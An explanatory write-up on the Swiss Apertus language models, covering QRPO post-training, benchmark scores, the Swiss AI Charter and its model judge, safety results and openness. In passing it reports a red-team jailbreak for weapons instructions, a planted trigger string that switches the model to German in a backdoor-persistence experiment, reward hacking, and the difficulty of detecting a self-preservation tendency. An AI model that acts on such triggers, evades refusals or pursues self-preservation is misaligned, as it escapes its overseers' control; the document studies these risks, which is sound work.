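Apertus did not use QRPO exactly as Matrenok and colleagues had published it. Following Tülu 3, an earlier open post-training recipe, the team divided the penalty strength β by the number of tokens in the completion, |y|:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(R_q(x,y)-\beta_y\log Z_y-\beta_y\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right],\qquad \beta_y=\frac{\beta}{|y|},\quad Z_y=\beta_y\,(e^{1/\beta_y}-1).$$

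The team set β to 5, which gave an average β_y of about 0.03, the value for an answer of about 167 tokens. This average lies between the 0.1 that Matrenok and colleagues recommend for large pipelines and the 0.0003 to 0.003 of their chat experiments.

The reason for the change is that a completion's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. With a fixed β of 0.03, a completion at quantile 0.1 should lose 26.5 units of log-probability whatever its length. In a 50-token answer, that makes the average token 41% less likely. In a 1,000-token answer, the average token loses less than 3%. Length normalisation evens this out:

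| Length of completion | β_y | Quantile above which probability rises | Target at quantile 1, whole completion | Target at quantile 0.1, average token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.1 | 0.77 | 10 times as likely | 13% less likely |
| 167 tokens | 0.03 | 0.89 | 33 times as likely | 15% less likely |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005 | 0.97 | 200 times as likely | 16% less likely |

The thresholds always lie well above 0.2 and below 1, so the two selected completions fall on opposite sides of them whatever their lengths. Training still works mainly by lowering the probability of bad completions. At the average β_y, the initial error on a bad completion is about seven to nine times as large as on a good one, compared with about 400 times in the best Llama run of the QRPO paper.

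### Is the partition function still exact?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they divide β by the length everywhere in the loss to keep the partition function correct. That is only true under a condition they do not state. The original Z is exact because the quantile rewards of all the reference policy's completions, taken together, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once β depends on length, each length has its own Z_y, and the target probabilities add up to

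$$\sum_{\ell}\Pr(|y|=\ell)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R_q/\beta_y}\,\big|\,|y|=\ell\big]}{Z_y}.$$

This sum equals one if the quantile rewards are evenly spread within every length, so that long and short answers to a prompt are equally likely to score well. The optimal policy would then also keep the reference policy's distribution of lengths. This is no longer guaranteed if the reward model tends to score longer answers higher, or shorter ones.

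Suppose the reference policy writes only answers of 50 or 1,000 tokens. If the long answers make up the top 5% of scores and the short ones the rest, the target probabilities add up to 161%. If the short answers make up the top 5% instead, the target probabilities add up to 39%. A model's probabilities always add up to 100%, so in either case the regression can only fit the targets approximately.

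The example is deliberately extreme. When β_y is small at every length, only completions with scores near the very top contribute to the sum, so the sum is close to one even if scores depend on length. The better argument for normalisation is empirical, since it consistently improved performance, including with DPO, which has no partition function to miscalculate.

### QRPO against DPO at 70 billion parameters

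The team compared QRPO and DPO, each in its standard and length-normalised forms. The two performed similarly on the 8B model, but QRPO did better on the 70B model, so the team chose length-normalised QRPO for both models.

This is the only evidence on how QRPO compares with DPO above 8 billion parameters, and it is weak. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the outcome in words, without reporting scores, the number of runs or how much they tuned each algorithm. The lead could be half a point or five points. The tie at 8B is consistent with the QRPO paper, where the method led clearly on Llama but not on Mistral.

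It is unclear why QRPO would benefit from a larger model. The rewards were nearly binary, so finer information about quality is unlikely to be the reason. The fixed targets might matter more in a larger model, or the team may simply have found better settings for one algorithm than for the other.

### How the models scored in 2025

The finished models did best on questions about culture and region, and worst on mathematics and code. The table compares them with two other fully open models, OLMo 2 32B and the much smaller SmolLM3 3B, and with Llama 3.3 70B, for which Meta published the weights but not the data. The two averages come from *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the report. All figures are percentages.

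| | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge (average) | 58.6 | 61.5 | 58.1 | 52.7 | 69.6 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 63.1 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 56.6 | 74.3 |
| Instruction following (average) | 70.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.9 | 77.6 | 88.2 | 83.6 | 94.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 18.2 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 51.8 | 60.3 |
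| HumanEval (code, ten attempts) | 67.0 | 73.0 | 69.0 | 89.7 | 95.8 |
| MBPP (code, one attempt) | 36.2 | 47.0 | 41.8 | 52.8 | 75.6 |

Apertus 70B had the highest average for cultural knowledge of any fully open model in the comparison. Llama's average was eight points higher, and it led by seven points on SwitzerlandQA, a test of Swiss regional knowledge that the Apertus team wrote. SmolLM3, with less than a twentieth of the parameters, outscored Apertus 70B on all four mathematics and code tests in the table. Apertus 70B also trailed on benchmarks that the team had held back during development, averaging 51.4 against 58.3 for OLMo 2 32B and 65.8 for Llama.

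The project attributes this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which most of the other models had gone through and Apertus had not. In RLVR, a program checks whether the model's answer is right, for instance by comparing a number or running tests, and the result is the reward. Matrenok and colleagues had tested QRPO with such rewards on LeetCode problems, but the QRPO training for Apertus used rewards from a reward model and a judge. The explanation is plausible for mathematics and code, where RLVR is known to help, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because the models also differ in size and pretraining data.

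These scores also cannot measure what QRPO contributed, because the benchmark tables include only the finished Apertus models and not the versions that had only been finetuned.

### Apertus 1.5

CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The new models continue the pretraining of the first generation, with 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. They accept images and audio, handle contexts of 262,144 tokens (four times as many as before), and have an optional thinking mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The team also rebuilt post-training, as Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report that followed in October:

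| Stage | Apertus, 2025 | Apertus 1.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | Text | Text, images and audio, plus a stage for long contexts |
| RLVR | None | Both models |
| Preference alignment | QRPO on stored completions | DPO, with online pairs for the 8B and both offline and online pairs for the 70B |
| Alignment with the charter | QRPO | SDPO, a self-distillation method, for the 8B only |

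DPO replaced QRPO in the new pipeline, although the team had found QRPO better at 70B. Xu and colleagues describe the pipeline in their introduction without explaining the switch. One possible reason, though this is a guess, is the move to online pairs. Matrenok and colleagues had tested QRPO only on stored data and had left its online use an open question, whereas online DPO was already familiar. The change is not evidence that QRPO had failed.

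Moalla appears to have had no credited part in the new version. The 1.5 report's author list includes Matrenok as a contributor but omits Moalla and Gulcehre. The Apertus team page names Hanna Yukhymenko and Valentina Pyatkin as the research engineers for post-training, lists several students working on RLVR, and still includes Gulcehre's laboratory among the project's collaborators. The duties in EPFL's job advertisement *Post-Training Engineer* fit the new pipeline. They include building environments for tasks with checkable answers, calibrating rewards, and debugging reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task.

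Swiss AI's model card *Apertus v1.5 8B* had no benchmark scores when the models came out. According to the October report, the new models improve on their predecessors on nearly every benchmark, and thinking mode adds up to 20 points in mathematical reasoning on the 8B model. The 8B leads fully open models of its class in knowledge, instruction following and cultural benchmarks. In instruction following, it also beats every open-weight model in the comparison.

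These gains don't show whether DPO or QRPO is better, because the pretraining, the finetuning data and the use of RLVR all changed at the same time. Outside researchers are now better able to compare the two methods, because the project has published checkpoints after finetuning and after RLVR for both model sizes, a checkpoint after DPO for the 8B model, and the pool of annotated completions from which it built its preference pairs. A researcher could train the RLVR checkpoint with QRPO and compare the result with the project's own DPO model.

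Schlag said at the launch that Apertus was not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents in-house, and the Basel news site Bajour uses it in its newsroom. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, a September 2026 assessment for the broadcaster Swissinfo (Ibrahim, 2026), counted more than four million downloads but found that weaknesses on key tasks still limited the model's competitiveness.

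## The Swiss AI Charter, safety and openness in Apertus

A general reward model could score most of the alignment prompts for correctness and helpfulness, but the other 72,698 raise questions on which people disagree because their values differ. Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue that ready-made reward models don't reflect the values of a particular population, citing research in which users' preferences varied between countries. For these prompts, the Apertus team wrote its own principles, the Swiss AI Charter, and had a language model score answers against them. The technical report credits no individual with the Charter, so its positions are the project's, not Moalla's own.

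### Finding the controversial prompts

The team used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to grade each prompt from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the answer would be the same whatever one's ideology, as with the capital of France. A 3 meant ideology would shape the core of the answer, as with whether parents should be able to opt their children out of parts of the curriculum.

The classifier's accuracy was 73% on 800 labels from volunteers at ETH Zurich and EPFL. No classifier could have matched every label, because the volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts, and any two of them gave the same label 66% of the time. The 73% also slightly overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the team tried four models with four instructions each and chose the best combination using those same labels. The other fifteen combinations scored between 59% and 72%.

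A misclassified prompt still went into training, but the wrong judge scored its answers. The controversial set also contained plainly harmful requests, such as one to flood online forums with misleading claims about vaccines, so the Charter had to cover refusals as well as political balance.

### The Charter and its judge

The Charter has eleven articles of three to nine clauses each and is just over two pages long. Some articles set general standards, such as accuracy, sound reasoning and courtesy. Others draw on Swiss politics. Under Article 7, for example, the model should favour consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and gradual steps over abrupt change.

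Article 10, on human agency, requires that ultimate control remain with humans. The system must serve human purposes without "developing, implying, or expressing separate interests", including self-preservation and power-seeking. Its answers should also help people make their own decisions and avoid unhealthy dependence.

The method is a form of constitutional AI, in which a model applies written principles in place of human ratings. The Llama and Qwen models used for the standard topics answered each controversial prompt as a persona, either drawn from a set of 200,000 or based on the Charter, and the finetuned Apertus model again added ten answers. The judge, again Qwen3-32B, received the full Charter, the prompt and one answer, and output only a number from 1 to 9.

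The team averaged the judge's possible scores for each answer, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each score. If the judge put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the answer scored 7.4. This produces fewer ties than whole-number scores would, and ties distort QRPO's quantile rewards. The judge also compared the five best answers in pairs. QRPO then used the resulting ranking as it used the reward model's scores on standard topics.

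A judge of this kind assesses only the text of an answer, so it can mark down a reply in which the model claims a wish to survive, but it cannot detect whether training has given the model a tendency toward self-preservation. For Article 10, the method therefore trains the model to talk like a system without interests of its own, which is weaker than what the article requires.

To check the judge, the team used Qwen3-32B to make good answers worse step by step, adding false facts, contradictions or typing errors, and measured how well the judge recovered the order. This did not test values either, because a judge could pass by detecting only bad writing, without applying the Charter. Qwen3-32B also sorted the prompts and wrote some of the candidate answers, so a bias towards its own style could have gone unnoticed.

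In slides from May 2026, Schlag (2026) describes using a diverse set of open-weight models as judges, with no direct human feedback. For the 2025 models, the technical report names only Qwen3-32B as a judge.

### What the survey measured

To find out whether the public shared these principles, the team surveyed Swiss residents recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Participants read each article in full and said how far AI chatbots should follow it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that about 88% of the 163 participants passed an attention check and that agreement averaged 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6%, for Article 6, under which the model should not give licensed professional advice.

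These figures don't quite match the published table of answers. Its eleven agreement rates average 96.4%, and about 91% of responses were "yes" if neutral answers are counted. The smallest non-zero share in the table is 0.5%, or one person in roughly 185, and 163 is 88% of 185. So 163 is probably the number of people who passed the check, and the percentages seem to include those who failed it. Approval was very high on any of these readings.

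However, the participants approved the principles without seeing any answers from Apertus. Few people would object to a chatbot being accurate or preventing harm, but people who agree on both may still disagree about what a neutral answer on immigration looks like. The survey therefore supports the choice of principles, but it gives no evidence that the judge applied them as Swiss residents would.

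It also offers little support for the claim that the Charter captures specifically Swiss values, because there was no comparison group from another country. When participants ranked the articles by importance in a second task, they put Article 2, on verified facts and sound reasoning, well ahead of the rest. Article 7, which draws most directly on Swiss political traditions, ranked among the lowest.

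### Did the Charter change the model's answers?

No published test isolates the effect of QRPO on how well Apertus follows the Charter. The Charter reached the model through 226 of the 4.2 million finetuning examples, through QRPO, and through a summary in the system prompt that the project recommends for chatbots. To isolate the effect of QRPO, the team could have given the same controversial prompts to the model before and after that stage and asked people, or a different judge, to compare the answers. The technical report has no such comparison, and none of its benchmarks measures adherence to the Charter.

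An appendix called the Constitutional Harms Test describes a set of prompts based on the Charter's article on preventing harm. Qwen3-32B used the article to derive nine classes of harmful behaviour, such as enabling discrimination, with three scenarios for each class and three prompts for each scenario. The appendix also includes an instruction for an evaluator to decide whether the harm occurred in the tested model's reply.

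The appendix gives the prompts and risk classes but no results. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that most of the text is machine-generated, that readers should treat it as a debugging log, and that their safety team does not endorse it. The test also covers only one of the eleven articles and does not check whether a model refuses legitimate requests.

### Safety results

The project ran standard safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with requests for help with harmful acts, from cybercrime to chemical weapons. Some requests are direct, and others are embedded in jailbreaks, which are texts people have written to get around a model's refusals. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises implicitly toxic statements. All figures are percentages.

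| | HarmBench, overall (lower is better) | Direct requests (lower is better) | Human jailbreaks (lower is better) | ToxiGen (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 | 70.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 35.2 | 16.2 | 39.0 | 80.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 78.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 82.3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 51.1 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 87.4 |
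| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 86.2 |

Apertus 70B refuses direct requests about as well as OLMo 2 32B, and no open-weight model in the comparison did better. Jailbreaks account for its poor overall score, which is worse than the scores of eight of the eleven other fully open models. The low figures for Qwen 2.5 and EuroLLM show that developers can train models to resist these particular jailbreaks and still release the weights.

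The project chose not to train Apertus to resist jailbreaks. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues leave jailbreak resistance to deployers, who can add separate filters. They also note that heavy safety training can make a model less useful. The argument about retraining is sound for people who are able to retrain a model. It is weaker for a public chatbot, where users can paste in a known jailbreak without access to the weights and the operator may not have added a filter. Retraining could also remove the Charter's influence, but the project still thought the Charter was worth training into the model.

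Since refusals can be removed, it is safer for the model not to know dangerous things. The project cites its filtering of the pretraining data as a safeguard of this kind, but the filters targeted opted-out websites, personal data and abusive language, not weapons. A manual test provides more relevant evidence. The safety team jailbroke Apertus and asked for instructions for improvised chemical, biological and similar weapons. The model returned fragments that might convince a layperson but were no more useful than other easily available sources. In other manual tests, Apertus resisted confirming false medical claims, though less reliably in languages with little training data. The team found nothing that it thought should delay the release.

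Safety training often works less well outside English, so the team also ran LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages. On crime, the 70B model's harm score (lower is better) ranged from 38 in Vietnamese to 44 in Korean, with English at 39. These scores are reassuring for the 12 languages tested, but the post-training data cover 149.

### Values from the start of pretraining

If anyone can remove values that developers add at the end of training, one response is to build them in earlier. EPFL's Data Science and AI Lab (dlab), led by Robert West, takes this view. It calls most current alignment "lipstick-on-a-pig alignment" because developers apply it after pretraining has fixed how a model represents the world. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, including West, 2026) argues that a model acquires most of its skills in pretraining, so values added later are superficial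 and easy to undo. It argues that skills and values would be harder to separate if the training data carried values from the first token.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides some experimental support. The researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut a misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Post-training weakened these effects but did not erase them. They present the method as a complement to post-training.

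An early experiment from West's lab, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short moral reflections to 10% of the documents used to pretrain 1.7-billion-parameter models. The average success rate of adversarial attacks fell by 63%, to 1.7%. A reader asked whether the gap between starting the reflections at the first token and starting them midway was statistically significant. The gap matters because adding values midway would be much cheaper than pretraining a new model.

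These results concern ordinary post-training and adversarial prompts. Deliberate retraining is a harder test, and an open-weight model has to withstand it. In a small experiment on a related question, the team planted false facts about Pokémon in the pretraining data of the first Apertus models, along with conversations that teach the model to answer in German after a certain string of characters. The aim was to study whether such behaviour lasts through normal post-training.

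The lab intends to bring its methods into Apertus. With $1 million from Coefficient Giving, it advertised for engineers to work with the Swiss AI Initiative and Martin Jaggi's laboratory. The engineers' tasks include designing the training of a 700-billion-parameter model, ten times the size of the largest Apertus so far, with a planned start in 2026. The lab still wants a strong post-training stage, and describes safety pretraining as "worthless" if it breaks under intensive reinforcement learning.

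### The case for full openness, and its cost

The project's main argument for publishing everything is that outsiders can then audit each step, from the pretraining mixture to alignment. Developers of open-weight models often reveal little about their data beyond its size. The project also argues, on legal and ethical grounds, that a model for public use should respect the wishes of the people who wrote its training data.

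Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may collect. The Apertus team retrieved the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, for the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text. If a site blocked any of the AI crawlers on the team's list, the team removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. The rule was opt-out, so a site with no robots.txt file counted as available.

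The team also trained the model with an objective called Goldfish to stop it from reproducing texts word for word. Goldfish leaves out 2% of tokens so that the model never learns a passage in full. To test this, the team inserted passages from old books up to 128 times, and the model generally reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen. The 22 clear failures among 10,672 test passages came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web holds many slightly different copies of these works, and Goldfish leaves out different tokens in each.

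In a table in his slides, Schlag compares Apertus with Qwen and DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and OpenAI's models. He lists only Apertus as having open training data and as complying with Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. This is the project's own assessment, and the table leaves out other fully open models such as OLMo. The technical report makes a weaker claim, that its filtering is "designed to yield" compliant models.

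Compliance also limited the finetuning data, because the team excluded datasets with non-commercial, share-alike or unclear licences. To measure the cost, it finetuned an unfinished 8B model on the Tülu 3 data with and without this filter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the average over 13 benchmarks fell from 0.443 to 0.417. These are not the averages. In all four configurations that the team tested, the "average" in the text is identical to the score on a single benchmark, BBQ, which measures social bias. The true means, computed from the full table, are higher:

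| | Before licence filtering | After licence filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 13 benchmarks | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| MMLU | 0.538 | 0.391 |
| MMLU, strict scoring | 0.513 | 0.253 |
| Mean of the other 11 | 0.455 | 0.456 |

The relative loss is 6.7%, compared with the 5.8% stated in the text, and all of it comes from two scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model probably didn't lose that much knowledge, since its score on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version, fell only from 0.529 to 0.500. The larger fall under strict scoring suggests that the filter removed examples that had taught the model to present its reasoning and answer in the expected format. If so, developers could recover much of the loss with permissively licensed examples in that format.

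The experiment covers only finetuning licences, so it remains unknown how much the smaller pretraining corpus hurt performance. Ibrahim reports that some users called Apertus "unusable" within weeks of its launch, but it is impossible to tell from their complaints whether compliance was the cause.

### What Moalla has said and done

Moalla's contribution to open research is better documented in code than in stated opinions. The Apertus post-training code builds on the Python Machine Learning Research Template, which the technical report credits to Moalla. On a personal page, Moalla expresses pride in the template as infrastructure for reproducible machine learning, and in "award-winning reproducibility studies". The page lists one such study, a 2023 reproduction of Behavior Transformers, a method for learning from demonstrations, written with Manuel Madeira, Lorenzo Riccio and Joonhyung Lee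 for *ReScience C*, a journal devoted to replications. Moalla also mentions building the system that safely ran model-written code for the QRPO experiments.

Moalla's four Bluesky posts between December 2024 and September 2025 were all about this research. Two promoted the PPO paper, and one promoted the template, which Moalla called "a game-changer". In the other, on 15 July 2025, Moalla announced QRPO as a way to do "simple LLM RL fine-tuning with rewards" on offline data.

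The item closest to a position on open models is a repost from 3 September 2025. In it, the institutions that built Apertus argue that the next generation of open language models should be "inclusive, compliant, and multilingual by design". Moalla added no comment, so the repost shows support for the release at most. Neither the posts nor the personal page contains a stated view on AI risk, regulation, or whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models.
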